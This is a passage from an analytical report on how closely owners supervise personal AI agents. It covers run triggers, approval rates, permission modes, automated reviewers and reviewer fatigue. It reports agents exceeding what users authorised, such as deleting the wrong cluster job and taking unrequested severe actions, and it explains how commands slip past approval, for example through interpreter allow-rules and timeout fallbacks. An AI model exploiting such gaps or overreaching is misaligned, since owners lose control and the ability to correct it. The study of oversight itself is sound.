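Runs started by outside events should be counted separately because someone else chooses both when the agent runs and what it reads. A sender who wants to manipulate the agent can write at 2 a.m., while the owner is asleep, and have it respond at once. The distinction from scheduled runs is not sharp, because a heartbeat that checks the inbox every half hour will read the same email at 2:30 and may take the same action. The owner is asleep in either case, even though the log records the first run as started by an outside event and the second as started by a schedule.

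### Schedules that people write and check

An agent can run almost entirely on a schedule and still be closely supervised. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) set up thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents. Cron jobs started a session for each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent in a week. The researchers wrote the seven-step checklist used in every session, did not let any agent rewrite its SOUL.md, and manually restarted sessions that ran into limits. Nearly all the runs were scheduled, but these agents got closer attention than most personal agents are likely to get.

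The same can be true of a private owner. Someone might spend an evening writing and testing a cron job that confirms the next day's appointments, have it run at 8:00, and read the result while there is still time to correct a confirmation. The measure counts this job the same as one that the agent created for itself and nobody has looked at since.

The owner can also easily improve the figure without supervising any more. If they delete the two daily cron jobs and instead type "go" twice a day to start the same work, 14 runs a week no longer count as scheduled, and the scheduled share of consequential actions falls from 40% to 10%. The typing takes perhaps a minute over the week, and the owner reads nothing.

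The measure records who or what started each run. This is useful because a person who starts a run is at least awake and thinking about the agent. The measure doesn't show whether they stay to watch the run.

### What an outsider can tell from timestamps

The owner can look up each trigger in the log. Someone who receives a strange message from an agent, or a researcher who studies thousands of agents, usually has only the times of the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to infer the triggers from these times. The press had reported that agents on Moltbook were founding a religion and declaring hostility toward humanity, and Li wanted to know how much of this came from people prompting their agents.

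Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so whenever it suits them. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly even intervals and rises as they become less even. Li calculated it for the 9,838 authors with at least five posts in the forum's first fourteen days, leaving out comments because agents often write those in reaction to others.

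Only 18% of the forum's authors had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, and Li classified them as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the remaining 29.9% were ambiguous.

Li did not know what actually triggered any account's posts, and the classification was not significantly associated with either the content of the posts or the kind of Twitter account behind the agent. The main test therefore came from an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline after a security breach, for 44 hours according to Li, and owners had to log their agents in again by hand when it returned. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that agents with people actively behind them had come back first.

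The comparison figure of 36.9% does not match the rest of the study. If 54.8% of all classified authors score above 1.0, that should also be the overall share of irregular authors. The lower number may be left over from Li's preliminary analysis, which covered ten days and found fewer irregular authors. With 54.8% as the baseline, the difference is 33 percentage points, not 51.

The remaining 33 points are hard to interpret, because the outage itself makes timing irregular. Li removed intervals shorter than one second but no long ones. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, has a coefficient of 1.02 and so counts as human-influenced. Every author who posted before the outage and returned afterward has such a gap, unlike those who never returned. Early returners would therefore tend to look irregular even if no person had prompted any of their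 posts.

The account of the outage has other problems:

- Li's start and end times, 17:35 on January 31 and 13:25 on February 3, are 68 hours apart. A start on February 1, the date Li gives elsewhere, would make it 44.
- Either way the forum was offline for the whole of February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on that day.
- Li explains the early return of irregular authors by saying that regular agents had to wait for their owners to log them in. But when 47.9% of active authors proved regular in the days after the restart, Li's explanation was that these agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did.

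Li finished the study quickly, within three weeks, and warns that errors may remain. The outage may still provide some evidence for the classification, but it isn't enough on its own.

Other researchers have reached very different numbers for the same forum. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and wanted to exclude agents whose owners might be posting by hand. A classifier that combined several features of timing flagged 942 agents, or 8.8%. A cruder filter, based only on how much the intervals between posts varied, flagged 2,142, or 20.1%.

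These shares aren't directly comparable with Li's much higher 54.8%, because the denominators differ. An agent needs at least three posts before its intervals can vary, and only 4,197 of the agents had that many. If the simple filter flagged only agents it could assess, it flagged about half of them, which is close to Li's result. The classifier with more features flagged fewer than half as many agents as the simple filter, which suggests that many agents with uneven intervals don't otherwise look as if a person is operating them. Luo and colleagues used both methods to check whether their main result held, not to estimate how many owners post by hand.

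Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. They looked at the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of a 40-day period and found 99 of them irregular. These agents were plainly automated, since more than a quarter of the intervals between their actions were shorter than one second, with long idle periods between the bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and called anything from 0.7 upward irregular, so their figure isn't directly comparable with Li's. Their result shows that software can produce very uneven timing, but not what started each burst, which could have been a timer, an incoming post or a person running a script.

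### Why a scheduled agent can look irregular

Li's method assumes that an agent on a timer posts at even intervals, but the timer only wakes the agent, which may then decide it has nothing to post. Wilson and colleagues gave their agents a checklist that made posting optional ("if inspired"). Rate limits and failed verification puzzles also kept some of their agents' output from appearing.

The effect on the coefficient of variation can be calculated. Suppose the agent wakes at a fixed interval *T* and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next, *N*, then follows a geometric distribution:

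P(*N* = *k*) = (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*

Its mean is 1/*p* and its standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*. The time between posts is *N* × *T*, so both values are multiplied by *T*, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at every wake-up has a coefficient of 0. If it posts at one wake-up in ten, the coefficient is √0.9, or about 0.95, even though a timer started every run. To score below 0.5 and count as autonomous, the agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

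Li's own data suggest that few agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook instructed agents to check the forum every 30 minutes, whereas Li gives a minimum of four hours. They may disagree because Moltbook changed its instructions several times. Half-hourly checks fit Li's data better, because the median agent in Li's autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, and an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post only six times. An agent that wakes every half hour and posts five times a day, the median for Li's human-influenced group, posts at about one wake-up in ten.

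On these assumptions the coefficient approaches 1 as *p* falls, and exceeds 1 only through chance variation in short records. Skipped posts alone would thus put most scheduled agents in Li's ambiguous group. Interruptions to the schedule can raise the coefficient further. OpenClaw's documentation includes an example that restricts heartbeats to the hours from 9:00 to 22:00. An agent with this setting that posts at every half-hourly heartbeat has 25 half-hour intervals and one 11.5-hour interval each day, which gives a coefficient of 2.29. Li considers any value above 2.0 strongly suggestive of human prompting.

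| Fully scheduled agent | Coefficient of variation | Li's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at half of its wake-ups | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts at one wake-up in ten | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for two weeks, with one 44-hour outage | 1.02 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half hour, but only from 9:00 to 22:00 | 2.29 | Human-influenced |

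*How five agents that only a timer wakes would score.*

Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence that a person is prompting the agent. It can come from a person who prompts on a whim, but also from an agent that skips most of its turns, is inactive at night or reacts to other people's posts.

Regular timing is better evidence, but its strength depends on the interval. Posts every 30 minutes through several nights almost certainly come from a timer. Daily posts may not. An agent whose owner asks for a post each morning between 8:00 and 9:00 would score about 0.02 and count as autonomous. A nightly gap is also ambiguous, because it can come from the owner sleeping or from a heartbeat restricted to certain hours.

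A better way to detect a timer would be to check whether posts cluster at the same minutes of the hour. An agent that wakes at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00 but usually stays silent will still post shortly after the hour or half hour when it does post, while a person's prompts should be spread more evenly. Skipped posts would not blur this pattern, though runs of varying length and delayed heartbeats would.

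Even knowing for certain what started a run would not show how closely a person supervised it. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) presents three Moltbook agents whose machine signatures, in her view, rule out a human puppeteer. Such evidence can show that software sent the posts, but the owner might have dictated the subject in HEARTBEAT.md the night before, or might read each post within minutes and delete the bad ones. The 59-hour activity record in one of the incidents discussed later has the same limitation. Outsiders also can't work out what share of an agent's runs a schedule started, because they never see the heartbeats that end without a message.

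## Share of actions approved beforehand

An answered approval prompt is better evidence of supervision than the owner's messages or the agent's triggers, which show at most that the owner was nearby. The answer records the owner's decision about one action before the agent takes it. The share of actions approved beforehand is the number of prompts the owner approved divided by the number of actions, and it depends heavily on which actions are included in that total.

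### What to divide by

An owner could honestly report any of three figures as "the share of actions I approved", depending on which actions they count. In the invented week, the owner approves 300 prompts, 50 of them for consequential actions. Those approvals cover 15% of all 2,000 actions, 100% of the 300 actions that raised a prompt, and 50% of the 100 consequential actions.

The table shows how each figure responds when something about the week changes.

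| Change to the invented week | All actions | Prompted actions | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100% | 50% |
| The agent makes 500 more web searches, without prompts | 12% | 100% | 50% |
| The owner adds prompts for 700 harmless reads and approves them all | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The owner writes rules that remove every prompt for a consequential action | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
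| The owner refuses 10 of the 50 prompted consequential actions | 14.5% | 97% | 40% |

*The share of actions approved beforehand, with three denominators.*

Dividing approved actions by prompted actions measures how often the owner agrees with the agent, so an owner who has switched off every prompt but one can still score 100%. Dividing by all actions is little better, because the figure can more than triple when the owner starts approving harmless reads and barely change when payments and emails go ahead without a prompt. The share of consequential actions approved beforehand is the one to report because it ignores harmless reads and drops to zero when the prompts for payments and emails disappear.

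The last row shows a fault in all three figures. An owner who refuses ten actions scores lower than one who approves everything, despite supervising at least as closely. The remedy is to report the number of refusals separately and also add them to the numerator, which then counts every consequential action the owner decided on, so the share stays at 50%.

It also helps to calculate the share separately for runs the owner started and scheduled runs. The overall share was 50%, but the owner decided on 50 of the 60 consequential actions in the runs they started and none of the 40 in scheduled runs.

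### How a command goes ahead without a decision

OpenClaw's settings for shell commands illustrate most of the ways in which an action can skip the owner. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains three of them:

- **security** determines which commands may run. "Deny" blocks them all, "allowlist" permits those on a list, and "full" doesn't require a match with the list.
- **ask** determines when a prompt appears. "Off" means no ordinary prompts, "on-miss" means a prompt for any command that isn't on the list, and "always" means a prompt every time, even for commands the owner has permanently allowed.
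- **askFallback** applies when a prompt is due but nobody is reachable, or when the prompt times out. "Deny" blocks the command, "allowlist" runs it only if it is on the list, and "full" adds no restriction of its own.

Owners usually set the first two together by choosing one of the five modes in OpenClaw's *Permission modes*.

| Mode | security | ask | What happens to a command that isn't on the list |
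|---|---|---|---|
| deny | deny | off | OpenClaw blocks it, as it blocks every command |
| allowlist | allowlist | off | OpenClaw blocks it without a prompt |
| ask | allowlist | on-miss | The owner decides |
| auto | allowlist | on-miss | An automated reviewer decides or passes it to the owner |
| full | full | off | It runs |

*OpenClaw's modes for commands on the owner's machine.*

OpenClaw's default security setting is "full". In May 2026, its *Exec approvals* page said that commands ran without prompts by default on the host, the machine where they run, and nicknamed this "YOLO". OpenClaw had removed that sentence by June, but the default stayed the same. *Exec tool* still described running without approval as the default in October, and in late November 2026 the approvals page listed the defaults as "full" for security and "off" for ask. Commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment,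 start from "deny", but sandboxing is off by default.

In May, the documentation page for the fallback included "full" in its table of default behavior but gave "deny" as the default elsewhere. Since June, it has consistently listed "deny" for owners who leave the setting out. The fallback matters most at night. If an owner asks for a prompt before every command but has set the fallback to "full", a command at 3 a.m. can run without approval once the prompt times out.

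An owner who has never changed these settings has therefore approved 0% of the agent's commands. The share of prompted commands that the owner approved is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The owner in the invented example, who received 300 prompts, must have tightened the settings. Even tightened settings cover only commands, so a mail tool that doesn't use the command line needs its own approval step.

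When a cron job needs approval to run a command, OpenClaw sends the prompt only to connected apps that can display it, never to chat channels, and denies the request immediately if no such app is connected. If the owner chooses "Always allow", OpenClaw creates a standing rule for that exact command in that job. The rule lasts until the owner revokes it, it reaches an expiry date the owner has set, or someone changes what the job does. If the job runs the command twice a day, one approval can cover about 730 executions a year.

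### Standing rules and bypass modes

Many users of Claude Code have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash, the tool the agent uses to run shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters (programs such as Python that execute code), which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode, which skips almost all prompts and safety checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

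Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything, but if they are shares of rule writers, about half of them did, or 24% of all users. The 62% is also hard to interpret because it includes people who used one of the shortcuts only once. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing prompts with an automated reviewer. They describe people who use a coding agent, and owners of personal agents may behave differently.

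A rule that allows an interpreter is broad because it checks which program the agent starts, not the code that program runs. An owner who adds the rule Bash(python:*) so that the agent can add up the month's expenses has approved every command that starts Python, whatever comes after. With the option "-c", the command can include a complete program, and a few lines of Python can delete a folder, upload the contents of a mailbox or start another program. Python can delete files even if the owner requires a prompt for "rm", the usual command for deleting them.

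Owners can set narrower rules. OpenClaw's strictInlineEval setting requires a separate approval for code written directly into a command, though it is off by default and some full-permission sessions skip it. An owner can also restrict a rule to certain arguments, so that Python may run safe.py but not other.py. Such a rule checks only the file's name, so an agent that can edit files might rewrite safe.py before running it.

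### Whether a rule counts as approval

Actions allowed by a standing rule should not count as approved beforehand, even though an owner might see the rule as an early approval. The owner decided about a class of actions without seeing any of them. If these actions counted, an owner could raise the consequential share from 50% to 100% with a single rule that allows everything. A standing rule is still better than a prompt in some ways, because the owner can write it when they have time to think and it works the same way at any hour.

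Actions allowed only by a standing rule should therefore stay out of the numerator, but some standing rules do protect the owner. Suppose one rule lets the agent pay invoices, and another lets it pay €40 a month to the phone company's account. If someone changes the account number on a phone invoice, the payment still goes through under the first rule, but the agent has to ask under the second because the account no longer matches. The log should record which rule allowed each action and whether that rule fixes the detail that could do harm, such as the recipient, the amount or the exact file. Actions under a rule that fixes this detail can count as checked against that kind of harm, even though nobody approved them individually.

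As with OpenClaw's AGENTS.md, instructions to Claude Code don't change what the program allows, according to Anthropic. Claude Code's automated reviewer considers limits such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so it can lose them when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

### An experiment with rules that users wrote

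Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background can protect themselves by writing their own rules. In August 2026, 113 participants in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading bank transactions and private messages.

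One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions in advance into those to allow and those to refer to the participant, and all seven overreaching actions were referred. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

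| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

*Results of Yan's experiment, before statistical adjustment.*

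The group with rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants with rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Rules did not reliably save time, although Yan expects them to save more over longer use because people write them only once.

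Protection was weak mostly because participants approved overreaching actions when prompted, not because their rules let those actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know this when they wrote the rules. Across all categories, "never" blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 necessary ones.

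It is unclear why the third group approved so many of the actions it saw. Some participants had already used "never" rules to block actions they disliked, which would leave more acceptable ones for the prompts. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate, because that rate includes every action those rules stopped.

Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after the random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 participants with rules. For anyone worried about harm, the larger problem is that the overreaching actions were mostly mild, so the blocking rates don't show how often people would stop a dangerous action. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved the call to the airport, and many may have been glad of it.

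In the group with rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of them, so 90% would appear in a log as approved beforehand.

### How to log an automated reviewer

Since August 2026, many Claude users have had few approval prompts to answer. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Later versions made auto mode the usual starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

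In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except broad ones such as those for interpreters. It then allows read-only actions and file edits in the working folder, with some exceptions, and sends most of the rest to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user. Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations.

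OpenClaw's reviewer works similarly but only in "auto" mode, which the owner has to turn on. It can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it and give the agent a reason, or pass it to the owner. OpenClaw also passes the command to the owner when the reviewer fails or takes too long.

The log's field for the answer to a prompt should therefore include who or what gave it.

| Entry | When to use it | Does it count as a decision by the owner? |
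|---|---|---|
| Person | The owner answered a prompt, with yes or no | Yes |
| Rule | A standing rule or an earlier "don't ask again" settled it | No |
| Reviewer | An automated reviewer allowed or blocked the action | No |
| Fallback | A prompt was due, but nobody answered | No |
| None | No prompt was configured, bypass mode was on, or the program let the action through unreviewed | No |

*Who or what decided on an action.*

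If the reviewer passes an action to the owner, or the owner overrides a block, the entry is "person". The entry is "reviewer" only if the reviewer examined the action. If Claude Code allowed an edit because the file was in the working folder, the entry is "none", even if auto mode was on.

Suppose the owner in the invented example turns on a reviewer that settles 45 of the 50 prompted consequential actions and passes the other five to the owner. The share the owner decides on falls from 50% to 5%. The owner is supervising less, but this doesn't necessarily make the agent more dangerous, since the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's own tests. If the log records the reviewer's answers as approvals, the measured share will still be 50%. The clearest report gives all three figures: the owner decided on 5% of consequential actions, the reviewer on 45%, and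 neither on the remaining 50%.

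## Why approval stops fewer bad actions than it appears to

The protection an approval prompt gives depends on the owner's catch rate, the share of harmful actions the owner stops when asked to approve them. Few owners know their catch rate, and owners can infer almost nothing about it from the share of prompts they approve.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose 0.5% of the actions an agent asks about are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses all of those and approves the other 99.5%, while someone who never looks approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point, even though the second reviewer stops none of the harmful actions.

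People also refuse harmless actions, because the agent misunderstood them or because they changed their minds. If *b* is the share of prompted actions that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses, then:

refusal rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

When *b* is tiny, the refusal rate depends almost entirely on *f*.

| Reviewer | Refuses, of 5 harmful actions | Refuses, of 995 harmless actions | Approval rate |
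|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Careful, and particular about details | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Particular about details, but blind to danger | 0 | 30 | 97% |

*Four imaginary reviewers, each answering 1,000 prompts.*

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every harmful action and the other catches none.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argued that the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. They may well, but the rate would be the same if most users were careful. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. The increase doesn't show that users approve by reflex either, since agents may have started asking for fewer things that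 people object to.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting, but only 3% of single permission requests. The difference suggests that people do read and object when they have something substantial to consider, but it could also arise because a plan contains many steps and a person may reject it over any one of them. Someone who independently objected to 3% of steps would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97^16). People also commonly reject a plan to ask for changes to a draft, so the two rates measure different things.

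### The seeded test

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly. The tester places harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions among ordinary ones and records how often the reviewer stops them.

Anthropic published the results of a large seeded test in the same August article. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

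The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. If sampling error were the only source of error, the true rate for such testers would be between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
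|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

*Outcomes for the 1,053 planted commands.*

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They caught 143 of all 1,053 commands, so if the two reviewers' misses had been independent, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the software were therefore also somewhat harder for people. Counting a refusal by either reviewer as a catch would raise the total only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who just clicks through prompts adds very little to the automated reviewer. However, Willison (2026), a software developer who discussed the results on his blog, pointed out that the automated reviewer still misses 11%.

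The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the planted command appeared at a random point. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, so part of the decline could be because they make up more of the testers who reached 50.

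### How far the result carries over

Anthropic paid for the test and used it to justify making auto mode the default, so the result should be independently replicated. But Anthropic's involvement doesn't account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The conditions of the test matter more than that involvement to the owner of a personal agent.

The testers were working on someone else's project, so a deleted database would not have hurt them. Owners have their own money and friendships to protect and should be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An email to the wrong one of two people called Anna is much harder to notice. Owners could therefore catch more bad actions than the testers did, or fewer, and nobody has measured how large these differences are.

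Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% catch rate is a group average. It could be that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. An owner can't tell from the average which kind of reviewer they are.

The participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, but they answered far fewer prompts, and a larger share of the actions were objectionable. The catch rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the person, so 13.6% is best treated as a warning about long sessions of technical prompts.

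The automated reviewer's 89% also depends on the setting. In a test Anthropic described in its earlier article, a previous version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what an employee authorized. Employees had refused some of these actions themselves, so people do catch such actions in real work. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

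### Evidence from real work

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. One scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

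Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they also depend on how readily the pipeline flags manual and automatic sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 of each, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. At the published rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse overall. The real flagging rates might equally widen the gap in auto mode's favor, but Anthropic doesn't give them.

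Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt because a standing rule allowed them. The comparison is consistent with the seeded test but adds little to it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. A personal agent that handles mail and bookings does most of its consequential work through such tools.

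People who review an agent's results carefully don't necessarily review its requests for approval carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more casually, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the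 true figures may be higher.

### Habituation and automation bias

One reason people approve without looking is habituation, which means they respond less and less to something they have seen many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with 102 students (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and had quizzed them to check that they knew the list.

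At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%. They had seen only about five warnings a day, while the owner in the invented week answers 300 prompts, or about 43 a day. More than a third of the students' warnings listed a forbidden permission, so they regularly practiced refusing. An owner whose agent rarely asks for anything harmful doesn't get that practice.

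Two of the findings suggest remedies. The rejection rate fell only to 76% for students whose warnings kept changing in color, layout or animation. Responses also partly recovered after a day without warnings, so an owner may pay more attention to the first prompts of the morning than to the last ones at night.

Research on medical alerts complicates this explanation. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to 1.27 million reminders from a records system, such as notes that a patient was due for a vaccine. Accepting a reminder meant acting on it, so ignoring one is comparable to approving an agent's action unread. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were a further 10% less likely to accept one for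 each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Ancker and colleagues found evidence that people pay less attention when they get many uninformative alerts, but no evidence that they respond less to an alert just because it has been in use longer. The study was observational, and clinicians were probably right to ignore some repeated reminders. The findings suggest that an owner should remove useless prompts first. In the invented week, 250 of the 300 prompts concern inconsequential actions, and each of them makes the owner slightly more likely to approve the other 50 without checking.

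Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. Unlike habituation, it can affect the first prompt, because it comes from trust in the system rather than repetition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on human oversight, describes experienced developers who assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

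Their own survey shows a pattern that automation bias would explain. They compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work with how those developers handled the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. These correlations were weak to moderate, between 0.16 and 0.43, and don't show that trust was the cause. But they are evidence against the idea that people who give an agent more freedom compensate by examining its requests more closely.

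### Missing context and pressure to finish

Even an attentive owner may be unable to judge an action from what the approval prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that prompts that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context leave the user essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of 290 problem reports. One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows everything in a script that the prompt doesn't show.

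Sometimes the approval prompt shows the complete action but not how the agent chose it. In an incident Anthropic recorded internally, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt for deleting that job would have looked like exactly what the user had asked for. Someone who asks their own agent to pay the plumber has the same problem if the prompt shows an account number but not that the number came from an email received that morning.

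Better information seems to make approval more effective. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Careful people may simply do both, although careful code review in general showed no such association. For a personal agent, the equivalent would be an approval prompt that shows the recipient, the amount, the old and new account numbers, and where the new number came from.

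The owner also knows what they meant, which the automated reviewer has to infer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. An owner who reads the prompt can tell at once whether they consented.

Reading takes time, though, and prompts usually arrive when the owner wants to get something else done. To test how much timing matters, Jenkins et al. (2016), in *How Messages That Interrupt Can Make Us Vulnerable*, paid 856 people to watch a short video online and summarise it, and at some point showed each of them a message from the Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software. When the message appeared in the middle of something, 74% to 87% ignored it, with the highest figure among people copying a code they needed to get paid. When it appeared at a pause, such as while a page was loading or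 after the video, 22% to 46% ignored it.

People in that experiment could ignore the message and carry on, whereas an agent that needs approval usually waits for an answer. For an owner in a hurry, the quickest way to get the result is to say yes. The experiment therefore shows how strongly an interruption reduces attention, but not how often owners wrongly approve actions. Similarly, hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. An owner can reduce this pressure by having the agent hold prompts that aren't urgent, then answering them together when there is time.

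### Signs in the log

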